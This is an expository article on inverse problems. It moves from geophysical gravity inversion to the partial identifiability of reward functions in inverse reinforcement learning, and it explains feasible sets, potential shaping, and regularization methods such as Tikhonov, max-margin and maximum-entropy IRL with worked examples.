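# One answer or many: how to report inferred rewards and values when several explanations fit the evidence

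## Inverse problems and three ways to answer when many solutions fit

An inverse problem is the task of working back from observed effects to their hidden causes. In a CT scan, for example, detectors record how much X-rays weaken as they pass through a body, and a computer reconstructs the tissue densities that would weaken them by that much. Geologists infer ore bodies from gravity readings, and economists infer preferences from purchases. Inferring what a person values from what they do is also an inverse problem, and as is usual with such problems, many different answers fit the evidence equally well. Geophysicists have dealt with this difficulty for decades, so this section starts with their field.

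### A buried sphere

Every inverse problem has a forward problem behind it, running from cause to effect. Suppose a ball of dense ore lies underground. Gravity on the surface above it is then slightly stronger than elsewhere, and the University of South Florida's *The Buried Sphere* gives the extra vertical pull at a horizontal distance x from the ball's centre:

g = C · Δρ · a³ · z / (x² + z²)^(3/2)

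Here a is the sphere's radius, z is the depth of its centre, Δρ is the density contrast (how much denser the ore is than the rock around it), and C is a constant. This formula is a forward model, a rule that predicts what an observer would measure if a given hidden cause were present. For a sphere 50 metres in radius, 100 metres down, with a contrast of 2,000 kilograms per cubic metre, the extra pull directly overhead is less than a millionth of ordinary gravity, which surveyors can still measure.

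A prospector can work out some of the sphere's properties from the gravity readings. In the University of Alberta's *Gravity anomalies of some simple shapes* (2006), a set of lecture notes built on this example, students find the depth by multiplying the distance at which the pull drops to half its peak by 1.306. They then use the peak to calculate the excess mass. They can't find the radius and the density contrast separately, because the two enter the formula only through the product Δρ · a³. A sphere with a radius of 80 metres and a contrast of about 488 produces the same pull at every point on the surface as the 50-metre sphere with a contrast of 2,000.

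All this assumes that the body is a sphere. Without that assumption, the ambiguity gets much worse. Yurtsever, Marzban and Meilă (2010), in *On the Gravitational Inverse Problem*, prove that infinitely many mass distributions (denser than the surroundings in some places, lighter in others) produce exactly zero gravity outside a given region. Adding one of these to a solution that fits the data gives another solution that fits. This is roughly because the unknown density is a function of three variables, while even perfect data amount to a function of two, since the field's values on one closed surface around the region determine the whole field outside it.

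Yurtsever and colleagues tried the common-sense requirement that density be positive everywhere, but it is too weak to give a unique answer, because a solid ball and a hollow spherical shell of the same mass pull identically from outside. They do get a unique answer by assuming much more about the unseen body: that the density at each distance from the centre is already known, that the body has no holes, and that any line through its centre of mass crosses its surface exactly twice.

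### Hadamard's conditions, and a problem with a line of answers

Mathematicians call a problem well-posed if a solution exists for any data, there is only one solution, and it changes continuously with the data. Continuity means that a small enough error in the measurements causes only a small error in the solution. If any of the three conditions fails, the problem is ill-posed. The conditions are named after the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard, but *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (Almasy, 2009) describes them as developing gradually. Hadamard's 1902 paper included only existence and uniqueness, he stressed continuity in 1923, and Richard Courant first stated all three together. Hadamard believed that problems arising from physical reality should be well-posed, and for many years mathematicians treated ill-posed problems as anomalies.

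The smallest example of failed uniqueness comes from GeoSci.xyz's *Nonuniqueness*, a teaching page by geophysicists at the University of British Columbia. It has two unknowns and one measurement:

m1 + 2·m2 = 2

The pairs (2, 0) and (1, 0.5) both fit, as does every other point on the line through them. Adding any multiple of (2, −1) to a solution gives another solution, because (2, −1) contributes 2 − 2 = 0 to the measurement. Almasy calls something that contributes nothing to the measurement an "invisible object". In the gravity problem, the invisible objects are the zero-gravity masses of Yurtsever and colleagues.

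Noise is a separate source of uncertainty. If the instrument is accurate only to within 0.1, a reading of 2 is compatible with any true value from 1.9 to 2.1, and the line of solutions widens into a band. A more accurate instrument narrows the band, but even a perfect one leaves the whole line. Repeating the same measurement doesn't rule out any solutions on the line either, but a different kind of measurement can. If someone also finds that m1 − m2 = 0.5, only (1, 0.5) is left.

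Noise can also violate the existence condition. If two readings of m1 + 2·m2 are 2 and 2.1, no values of m1 and m2 fit both. This failure is the easiest to repair, because the analyst can look for the best fit instead of an exact one.

Bednarski and Roith (2025), in *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*, rank failure of the continuity condition as the most difficult of the three. A problem can have a unique solution that is useless in practice because a small measurement error can change it greatly. Suppose the second measurement is nearly a copy of the first, say m1 + 2.01·m2 = 2.005. The two equations have exactly one solution, again (1, 0.5). But if the second reading is off by half a percent, at 2.015 instead of 2.005, the solution becomes (−1, 1.5). *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (2026) states that in linear problems like this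 one, the relative error in the data can grow by as much as a factor called the condition number, which is about 1,000 for these equations.

Real problems often have both defects. *A Spectral-Domain Pseudo-Inverse Method for True 3D Gravity Inversion* (2026) lists them separately for gravity surveys. The readings lie on a flat surface while the density fills a volume, so there are too few constraints. The pull of deep sources also fades so much with distance that small errors swamp it. Better gravimeters help with the fading but don't supply the missing constraints.

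### One model, an ensemble, or shared properties

Valentine and Sambridge (2021), in *Emerging directions in geophysical inversion*, treat what to report as a decision that comes before any choice of algorithm. Their starting point is that noise and non-uniqueness together leave a range of candidates that agree with the observations. They define noise to include both instrument error and every process that the analyst's assumptions leave out, and this broad definition will matter a good deal when the subject is a person. They distinguish three responses.

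An analyst can seek a single model. Since many models fit the data, the analyst adds a preference, for instance that the answer be as smooth or as small as possible, and reports the candidate that best satisfies it. This is called regularization, and Tikhonov's method is its classic form. The answer depends on the preference. In the toy problem, the point on the line closest to zero is (0.4, 0.8), but if "smallest" means the smallest sum of absolute values, the answer is (0, 1). *Normalising Flows for Bayesian Gravity Inversion* (2023) describes the single solution as the default of standard gravity methods, even though it is well known that a family of solutions exists.

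The analyst can instead seek an ensemble, a collection of candidates that represents the range of possibilities. If m1 and m2 can't be negative, the ensemble for the toy problem is the segment from (2, 0) to (0, 1), or a sample of points from it. Most geophysicists who work this way also use Bayesian methods to attach probabilities to the candidates, but one can build an ensemble without probabilities by keeping every candidate that fits well enough. Valentine and Sambridge think an ensemble can be more informative because it shows uncertainties and trade-offs. They also warn that it may require far more computation, and that decisions get harder without what they call the "(illusion of) certainty" of a single model.

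The third way is to look only for properties that every plausible model must have, rather than trying to recover a complete model. In the toy problem, m1 + 2·m2 equals 2 for every candidate, so 3·m1 + 6·m2 equals 6, but m1 alone could be anything. If negative values are impossible, m1 must lie between 0 and 2, and this range is also worth reporting. Backus-Gilbert theory is the geophysical version of this approach.

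That may sound like a poor consolation prize, but the gravity problem has a case where it delivers just what a mining company would want. Blakely, in *Green's Equivalent Layer*, shows that a buried body has the same outside field as a thin layer of mass spread over one of its surfaces of constant potential, so the field alone can't fix the body's shape. Yet if one adds up the vertical pull over the whole horizontal plane above, the total is proportional to the excess mass below, whatever its shape and however the density varies inside it. The surveyor can report the tonnage and stay silent about everything else. (Blakely is frank about the practical limits: no survey covers an infinite plane, and it is often hard to separate the pull of the target from that of other masses nearby.)

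### Values as the hidden cause

To put a person's values in the place of the ore, one needs a description of the person's situation and a forward model from values to behaviour. The standard description is the Markov decision process, or MDP. As Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it, an MDP consists of

- a set of states, the situations a person can be in, and a set of actions;
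- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state;
- a probability distribution over starting states;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to each step from state s by action a to state s′;
- a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, possibly at random. If a course of events brings rewards r0, r1, r2 and so on, its return is the discounted total:

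G = r0 + γ·r1 + γ²·r2 + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. Q(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. In each state, an optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q.

Reinforcement learning solves the forward problem of computing a good policy from a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Reward learning is the broader term for inferring a reward function from any evidence, most often observed behaviour or pairwise comparisons.

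For behaviour, the simplest forward model is that the person acts optimally. People make mistakes, so many IRL methods use the Boltzmann rule:

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b))

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in s. Every action has some chance, and better actions have a higher one. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. If there are two actions and their Q values differ by 1, a person with β = 1 takes the better one 73% of the time, and a person with β = 5 takes it more than 99% of the time. As β approaches zero the choice becomes a coin toss.

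Comparisons work differently. Someone looks at two courses of events, A and B, and states which is better. The usual forward model here is the Bradley-Terry formula, which has the same form as the Boltzmann rule, with two options and with returns in place of Q values:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β·G(A)) / (exp(β·G(A)) + exp(β·G(B)))

AI developers commonly fit a formula of this type to human judgements when they train a reward model. This network scores an AI system's outputs during training, in place of human judges.

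Both formulas are models of the person, just as the buried-sphere formula is a model of the ground, and all of Hadamard's conditions can fail for them. Existence fails when someone usually prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Bradley-Terry can't explain these preferences, because the return of tea would have to be higher than itself. Continuity fails when the person almost always makes the same choice. With β = 1 and two actions, taking the better one 99% of the time implies a gap in Q of 4.6, while taking it 99.9% of the time implies a gap of 6.9, so a difference of less than one percentage point in the observed frequency raises the inferred gap by half. If the person always takes the better action, the inferred gap is infinite.

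The solution isn't unique, because β appears in both formulas only multiplied by Q or G. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predicted behaviour exactly the same, so choices alone can't separate how much someone cares from how reliably they act on it. The prospector couldn't separate radius from density contrast for the same reason.

Scale is only the mildest of these ambiguities. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward function undetermined. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, likewise point out that if two reward functions imply the same preferences, no amount of preference data can distinguish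 them. This is called partial identifiability. The solutions again form a line, and more data of the same kind only narrows the band around it.

Ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits leads to the same outcome in the intended application, as Skalse and colleagues point out. Skalse and Abate add that someone who only wants a machine to imitate a skilled driver may not need the driver's true motives, but someone trying to understand a person's preferences needs to get them as right as possible. Ambiguity becomes a problem when the candidates differ in ways that matter for the intended use. Reward learning researchers have often responded by adding assumptions until only one reward function remains, according to Skalse and colleagues, who prefer to describe the ambiguity that the data leave.

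The subject here is that disagreement over what to report, and what to act on, when several reward functions explain the evidence about a person equally well. The options are a single regularized answer, a probability distribution over reward functions, the whole feasible set (every reward function consistent with the evidence under a given model of the person) without probabilities, or only the conclusions on which the whole set agrees. All four face the objection that the model of the person may be wrong, in which case the person's true values may not be among the reward functions considered.

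## What choices and comparisons leave undetermined in a reward function

Someone who wants nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another, so whatever they do is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere therefore explains any behaviour, a problem Ng and Russell (2000) already faced in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the paper that introduced IRL. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the zero reward still fits after any number of experiments. They add that no algorithm is guaranteed to recognise a person with no preferences, because such a person might happen to act exactly like someone with strong ones.

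A reward of 1 for whatever the person did and 0 for everything else fits optimal behaviour as well as a reward of zero everywhere does, and is also a silly explanation. Researchers who disagree about which reward function to report still agree on which ones fit, because that can be proved for any given model of the person.

### The feasible set

A person in state A can take action x, which leads to state B, or action y, which leads to state C. B and C are absorbing, so the person stays there whatever they do. The discount rate is 0.5. The true reward is 1 for taking x in A and 0 for everything else, but an observer sees only that the person takes x.

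There are two possible reasons for taking x: it may be better than y right away, or B may be a better place to be than C. Let d be the immediate reward of x minus that of y, and let e be the reward per step in B minus the reward per step in C. The later steps count for 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which adds up to 1, so

Q(A, x) − Q(A, y) = d + e

If the person acts optimally, the observer learns only that d + e is not negative. The true values are d = 1 and e = 0, but d = −1 and e = 2 also fit, as do d = 0 and e = 0.

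The general condition uses the advantage of an action, which is the expected return from taking it once and then following the observed policy, minus the expected return from following the observed policy throughout. If an action had a positive advantage, the person could do better by switching to it. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) therefore defines the feasible set as all reward functions under which no action in any state has a positive advantage. Under these reward functions, the actions the person takes have an advantage of zero.

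Ng and Russell wrote this condition as a set of linear inequalities for rewards that depend only on the state. In the notation of Amin and Singh, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a) · (I − γ·P_π)⁻¹ · R ≥ 0

P_a is the table of transition probabilities for action a, P_π is the same table for the observed policy, and (I − γ·P_π)⁻¹ · R lists how much each state is worth to someone following that policy. The inequalities require the person's choice to lead, on average, to states at least as good as those any other action leads to. Because the inequalities are linear, any weighted average of two reward functions that fit also fits.

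One can also write down every member of the set directly. With r(s, a) for the reward of action a in state s, averaged over the next states,

r(s, a) = −g(s, a) + V(s) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Here g is zero for actions the person takes and any non-negative number for actions they don't take, and V is any function of the state. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) proves a version of this for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Any choice of penalties g and values V gives a reward function that explains the behaviour. In the example, the true reward comes from V(A) = 1, V(B) = V(C) = 0 and a penalty of 1 for y. Changing only V(C), to −4, gives a different reward function that fits equally well.

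Behaviour with some randomness in it says more. If the person follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and takes x 73% of the time, the observer learns that d + e = 1, which is a line of solutions instead of half the plane. Cao and colleagues derive the whole set for a close relative of the Boltzmann rule, in which the person also gets a bonus, with weight λ, for keeping their choices unpredictable:

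r(s, a) = λ · log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

The probability π(a | s) of each action now determines the penalties. V is still unconstrained, which leaves exactly one unknown number per state. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 unknown rewards. The policy provides 30 independent numbers, so 10 remain undetermined.

A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits, unless the person chooses at random. But setting V to zero and λ to 1 makes each reward the logarithm of the action's probability, which fits any such behaviour perfectly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that compares IRL with its counterpart in economics, calls this the trivial estimator. It implies that people like doing whatever they tend to do.

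All these formulas assume that the person maximizes expected return, apart from the bonus. Çelikok and colleagues describe a captain whose favourite port lies beyond shark-infested water. The captain knows they are prone to steering errors, so they head for the second-best port by a route that leaves room for mistakes. Under the captain's true reward, the direct route has a positive advantage, so the true reward is not in the feasible set, even with unlimited observation of the captain.

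### Changes to the reward that leave the evidence the same

We can also describe the ambiguity by listing the changes to a reward function that don't affect the evidence. The simplest is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. This never changes which behaviour is optimal, and in Boltzmann behaviour, dividing β by that number cancels the effect, so we can't detect the scaling if β is unknown.

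Potential shaping is less obvious. It starts from a potential Φ, which is any function of the state, and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Entering a state with a high potential adds a bonus, and the next step subtracts a larger amount that equals the bonus after discounting. Over a whole trajectory, all the potential terms cancel except the first, so the return changes by −Φ(s0), where s0 is the starting state. This change is the same for every action available in s0, so their ranking stays the same.

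Suppose C has a potential of 4 in the example and the other states have none. The reward for x stays at 1. The reward for y rises from 0 to 0.5·4 = 2, and each step in C now gives a reward of 0.5·4 − 4 = −2. Taking y therefore brings 2 at first and then a discounted total of −2, which sums to 0, so x is still better with a total of 1. If x is ordering juice and y is ordering wine, both rewards lead a person to order juice. But the true reward describes someone who likes juice and is indifferent to wine, while the shaped one describes someone who enjoys wine twice as much as juice but suffers for it afterwards.

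Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. This works only if the process never ends. If the person can end it, a bonus for every step gives them a reason to delay ending it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) prove in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that scaling and shaping are the only changes guaranteed to preserve optimal behaviour unless one knows more about the environment. In a particular known environment, other changes may preserve it too.

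One of these is S′-redistribution, a term from Skalse and colleagues. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability and earns a reward of 1 either way. Changing the rewards to 3 for one state and −1 for the other keeps the average at 1, so someone who maximizes expected return acts the same. In the extreme case, a step that can't happen has no weight in the average, so its reward can be anything.

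Lastly, recorded behaviour puts no limit on the rewards in states the person can't reach from where they start. It only partly limits the rewards in states they could reach but avoid. Someone who always takes x instead of y, which leads to C, never shows how they would act in C, but the rewards there can't be high enough to make y the better choice.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Skalse and colleagues work out which of these changes are compatible with each kind of evidence, assuming unlimited evidence, a correct model of the person and a known β. In the table, "hidden" means that the change makes no difference to the evidence, and "visible" means that in general it does.

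| Evidence | Scaling | Potential shaping | Redistribution over next states | Rewards left free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded optimal behaviour | hidden | hidden | hidden | unreachable steps, and partly those in states the person avoids |
| Recorded Boltzmann behaviour | visible | hidden | hidden | unreachable steps |
| Boltzmann comparisons of whole courses of events from the start | visible | hidden if all starting states have the same potential | visible | unreachable steps |
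| Boltzmann comparisons of fragments | visible | visible | visible | impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | hidden | visible | visible | impossible steps |
| Comparisons of lotteries over whole courses | hidden | hidden if all starting states have the same potential | visible | unreachable steps |

Optimal behaviour also hides how much worse the rejected actions are, which is the free penalty g in the formula for the feasible set.

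Boltzmann comparisons of fragments leave only the rewards of impossible steps undetermined. A fragment can start anywhere and have any length, including zero. An empty fragment has a return of 0, so if β = 1 and someone prefers a one-step fragment to an empty one 73% of the time, that step has a reward of 1. Comparing one step in B with one step in C would also distinguish the wine drinker, who prefers the step in B 88% of the time, from the juice drinker, who is indifferent. Comparing whole evenings that start in A would not distinguish them, because the potential of A is zero and each evening has the same return under both reward functions.

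Real comparisons rarely have this much variety. If all the clips have the same length, adding a constant to every reward raises both totals by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change. If a person only compares answers to the same question, one can add a different constant for each question without changing any comparison. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, finds a similar limit in a model where new information shifts a person's choices. Those choices fix the relative appeal of options within a context, but not an absolute level.

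Error-free comparisons also reveal less than noisy ones if people follow the Boltzmann rule. Under that rule, people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the frequency of mistakes measures the size of the gap. Choices made without error reveal only the order. For example, knowing that someone ranks coffee above tea and tea above nothing doesn't settle whether they would give up a sure cup of tea for an even chance of coffee or nothing. Asking about lotteries of that kind reveals the sizes of the gaps, up to an overall scale. Skalse and colleagues warn that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If people's mistakes follow some other rule, the inferred gap sizes may be an artefact of the formula.

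### When an action leads somewhere new

Most of this ambiguity is harmless for someone who only wants to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment, but it can matter when the environment changes. Suppose y now leads to B instead of C, as if the wine no longer caused a hangover. The shaped reward gives 2 for y and 1 for x, so y is optimal under it. The true reward still gives 0 for y and 1 for x, so the right choice is x. The two reward functions were equivalent for the original choice, so no amount of data on that choice could have shown which one to trust here.

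In their survey, Rawat and Rust state the general result that reward functions which predict the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour once the transition probabilities change. This is a central problem for economists, who often infer preferences in order to predict the effects of a new policy. The survey's example is a study of Danish car buyers, who have long paid one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax varied little in past data, so the researchers estimated the buyers' preferences and used them to predict what would happen under other tax rates.

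The wine example depends on the modelling choice to attach the reward of 2 to taking y in A. If the bonus is instead for arriving in C, it disappears when y leads to B, and x is again the better choice. Shaping in this form is safe under any change of dynamics, as long as the discount rate stays the same.

But this doesn't help the observer much. If rewards can depend on the next state, the step from A to B by action y has its own reward, and that step was impossible in the original environment. Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose we assign arbitrary average rewards to all the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities differ between the old and new environments. Some reward function yields exactly those averages in the new environment and also matches the true reward function on everything an observer could learn from optimal or Boltzmann behaviour in the old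 environment.

Even a tiny change in the odds is enough. Suppose an action led to two states with equal probability and now leads to them with probabilities of 51% and 49%. Rewards of 50 and −50 average 0 before the change and 1 after it. But when the change is this small, the rewards may have to be extreme. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the same change can move the average by at most 0.02. The theorem sets no limit on rewards, so an observer who assumes one is in a better position than the theorem implies when the change is small. A limit helps much less when an action leads somewhere entirely new, as in the wine example.

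### Observing the same values in several environments

Changing the environment also provides evidence. The observer learned from the original choice that d + e = 1. If y is rerouted to B, both actions lead to the same place, so the choice depends on d alone. If the person still takes x 73% of the time, then d = 1 and e = 0, which rules out the wine drinker. The observer could also change the discount rate. At 0.9, the later steps add up to 9 instead of 1, so the choice depends on d + 9e. The true reward still predicts a gap of 1 between x and y, while the shaped one predicts a gap of 17.

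Cao and colleagues prove when two observations of this kind are enough. They consider two decision problems with the same states, actions and reward function but with different dynamics or discount rates. The pair is "value-distinguishing" if the equation

w₁(s) − γ₁ · Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) · w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ · Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) · w₂(s′)

can hold for all states and actions only when w₁ or w₂ is constant. Each side is the change that shaping makes to the reward in one of the two environments, so the condition means that no shaping other than a constant shift can go unnoticed in both. If it holds, there is either no reward function that explains both policies or just one, up to an added constant.

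Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. The unknowns are the values of the |S| states in each of the two environments, 2|S| numbers in all. Each state-action pair supplies one linear equation. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that 2|S| − 1 of the equations are independent. If the environments differ only in discount rate, a simpler test is to stack the differences between one action's transition matrix and each of the others, and check that the result has rank |S| − 1.

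The wine example fails the simpler test. It has three states, so the required rank is 2, but the rank is 1 because x and y have different effects only in A. The person never chooses whether to leave A, so their choices can't determine how pleasant A is compared with B and C.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee a usable answer because, as Cao and colleagues point out, nearly identical equations magnify errors here too. With discount rates of 0.5 and 0.51, an error of 0.01 in one of the inferred gaps changes e by about 0.25. Rolland and colleagues add that small errors in estimated transition probabilities can change the rank.

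The inference also assumes that the reward is the same in both cases. If the observations come from two people, one patient and one impatient, they must want the same things. The data will not always show when this assumption is false. In the wine example, any two gaps are compatible with some values of d and e, so data from two people with different tastes would produce a wrong answer.

Observing one person in one environment is sometimes enough if there is a deadline. With one step left, only d matters in A, and with two steps left the gap is d + 0.5e, so the approaching deadline acts like a change in the discount rate. Cao and colleagues assume that the reward doesn't change over time and that the observer knows the reward for the final state. They prove that the reward is then identifiable up to a constant if two conditions hold. There must be some time at which the person could be in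 any of the states, and different sequences of actions must divide the person's time among the states in as many independent ways as there are states.

An experimenter who can design the environments, such as a psychologist who can rebuild a mouse's maze, can narrow down the reward further. Amin and Singh assume that the agent is optimal and that its reward depends only on the state. They call scale, constant shifts and the zero reward "representational" ambiguity. No experiment can remove it, but it hardly matters whether the rewards of four states are written as (1, 2, 3, 4) or as (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). They call the rest "experimental" ambiguity. If the experimenter can choose any dynamics, a small, logarithmic number of experiments removes it. If only certain environments are available, choosing the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

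Rolland and colleagues also prove that some preferences can't be inferred however many people one observes. If part of the state changes by itself, unaffected by the person's actions or by the rest of the state, the reward isn't identifiable even up to a constant. In the case of weather, for example, a reward for sunshine adds the same amount to the return of every action, so nobody's behaviour shows how much they enjoy it. This gap is harmless while nobody can influence the weather, but it would matter to someone deciding whether to change it.

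### Narrower assumptions and additional feedback

Assumptions about the reward can replace missing observations. If the reward depends only on the current state, observing one person in one environment may be enough, and Rolland and colleagues note that the condition is the same rank test as for two discount rates. They also consider rewards that are weighted sums of k known features, such as speed and fuel use for a driver. For two observed environments, the test then requires a rank of 2|S| + k − 1, so it is easier to pass with fewer features. If no combination of the features amounts to a constant reward, the required rank is 2|S| + k, and passing the test determines the constant too.

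Economists often assume that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, for instance that buying nothing is worth zero. Boltzmann behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined, and this assumption supplies it. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but can produce wrong predictions elsewhere.

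The same goes for state-only rewards, as the wine example shows. If the reward depends only on the current state, x and y must be equally good in themselves, so d = 0 and e = 1. This state-only reward explains the original choice as well as the true reward does. But when y leads to B, it predicts that the person will be indifferent between x and y, while the true reward still favours x.

Adding another kind of feedback is safer, because it brings in new facts. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources leaves less ambiguity than either does alone whenever each can distinguish some reward functions that the other can't. But they also find that, in a fixed environment, most sources fail to distinguish similar sets of reward functions. For example, recorded Boltzmann behaviour adds nothing in principle to unlimited Boltzmann comparisons of whole courses of events in the same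 environment, since any change to the reward function that leaves the comparisons the same also leaves the behaviour the same. Comparisons of short fragments do add something to behaviour. The observer who knows only that d + e = 1 can ask the person to compare a step in B with a step in C, which gives e directly.

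## The case for one regularized answer

Even with extra observations and comparisons, the feasible set rarely shrinks to a single reward function. Most people who infer rewards in practice regularize. They add a preference, such as one for small or simple rewards, and treat the candidate that best satisfies it as the true reward. The best argument for regularizing comes from other inverse problems, where it makes answers stable.

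### What a penalty does

Here is another pair of nearly identical measurements:

m1 + m2 = 2

m1 + 1.001·m2 = 2.001

The only solution is (1, 1). If the last reading were 2.003, a change of a tenth of a percent, the only solution would be (−1, 3).

Tikhonov regularization, named after the mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, gives up the exact fit. It chooses the m that minimizes

|F(m) − d|² + α·|m − m₀|²

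The first term is the misfit, the squared distance between the forward model's predictions F(m) and the data d. The second penalizes solutions that differ from a prior guess m₀, which is often zero. The weight α sets how much the penalty counts. With m₀ = 0 and α = 0.01, the original readings give (0.997, 0.998) and the altered ones give (0.998, 0.998).

This works because the data barely distinguish (1, 1) from (−1, 3). Both give the same first prediction, and their second predictions differ by only 0.002, but |m|² is 2 for (1, 1) and 10 for (−1, 3). A small penalty is enough to outweigh such weak evidence, and it reduces accuracy only slightly where the evidence is strong.

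But if the truth is (−1, 3), the analyst still reports roughly (1, 1). In *Regularization Methods for Nonlinear Inverse Problems*, Kirisits, Mejri and colleagues (2025) call it a fundamental observation that nobody can bound the error of a regularized solution without prior information about the true one. Defenders of regularization accept this, but would add that dropping the penalty doesn't help, since the exact fit is badly wrong whenever the truth is (1, 1) and the instrument is off by 0.002.

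The weight has to suit the noise. With α = 1, both answers shrink to about (0.8, 0.8), and with α = 0.00000001, the altered readings give (−0.92, 2.92), so the instability returns. *Regula falsi based automatic regularization method for PDE constrained optimization* (2018) describes two common ways to choose the weight. The discrepancy principle picks the weight at which the misfit is about as large as the measurement error, because a closer fit may only reproduce noise. If each reading is uncertain by about 0.005, α = 0.01 is a good choice here. If the error size is unknown, the analyst can try a range of weights and plot the penalty term against the misfit. The curve is usually roughly L-shaped, and the analyst takes the weight at its corner, where a slightly better fit starts to require a much larger solution.

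Machine learning researchers more often hold back some of the data and keep the weight whose solution predicts it best. For rewards, this test can show how closely to fit the behaviour but not which member of the feasible set is the true one, because reward functions that predict the same behaviour do equally well on the held-back data.

One can also regularize without an explicit penalty. Many algorithms start from a guess and improve the fit step by step, and Kirisits and colleagues explain that stopping one early has an effect like that of a positive α. For the altered readings, with a well-chosen step size, the first step from (0, 0) reaches about (1, 1). Getting halfway from there to (−1, 3) takes about 11 million more steps.

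### Margins, entropy and reward models

When Ng and Russell introduced IRL, they penalized the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. This penalty favours reward functions that are zero in all but a few states, and raising its weight made the estimated reward simpler.

Their method also looked for a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a full algorithm on this idea. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or closeness to the kerb. A policy's expected return is then its weights multiplied by its feature totals, meaning how much of each feature it is expected to collect, with later steps discounted. The algorithm runs as follows:

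1. Pick any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights, with a length of at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most a chosen tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

At the end, a random mixture of the policies in the collection has feature totals within ε of the expert's.

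The algorithm takes one round on the juice and wine example. One feature records whether the person orders juice, and the other is their discounted time in state B, which follows a juice order. The weights are d, the immediate advantage of juice, and e, the advantage of each step in B over a step in C. A juice order has feature totals of (1, 1) and a wine order has (0, 0). If the algorithm starts with wine, the weights that best separate the two are (0.71, 0.71). The best policy for those weights is to order juice, which matches the person's behaviour exactly, so the algorithm stops. But its reward is wrong, since the true weights were (1, 0).

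Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, express the same idea in Tikhonov's form. For each demonstration, their misfit is

max over plans of [w·f(plan) + L(plan)] − w·f(demonstration)

and they add a penalty of (λ/2)·|w|². Here w is the list of weights, f gives a plan's feature totals, and L measures how much the plan differs from the demonstration, for instance by counting the places it visits that the teacher did not. The demonstration therefore has to beat very different plans by more than it beats similar ones. This rules out the reward of zero everywhere as a perfect explanation, because a zero reward gives the demonstration no margin over anything. The penalty can also be centred on a prior belief about the weights, like Tikhonov's m₀. Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on route planning for outdoor robots. An example path that kept to the road and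 a stealthier one through the same terrain led to different cost maps, and the planner reproduced each style in a region it had not been trained on.

Margins work badly when the demonstrator makes mistakes, because there may be no reward under which the demonstrations are both optimal and clearly better than everything else. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also object that many different mixtures of policies can match the same feature totals. They choose the probability distribution over paths that matches the observed totals and is otherwise as spread out as possible, which is what maximum entropy means. If actions have certain outcomes, this gives

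P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Σ exp(θ·f(other path))

where θ is the list of reward weights and the sum runs over all paths. The algorithm fits θ by maximum likelihood. At each step, it raises the weight of any feature that people collect more of than the model predicts, and lowers the weight of any feature they collect less of.

The maximum-entropy model differs from the Boltzmann rule, which applies to one action at a time. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first road. The Boltzmann rule splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the lone route gets 50% and the others get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third.

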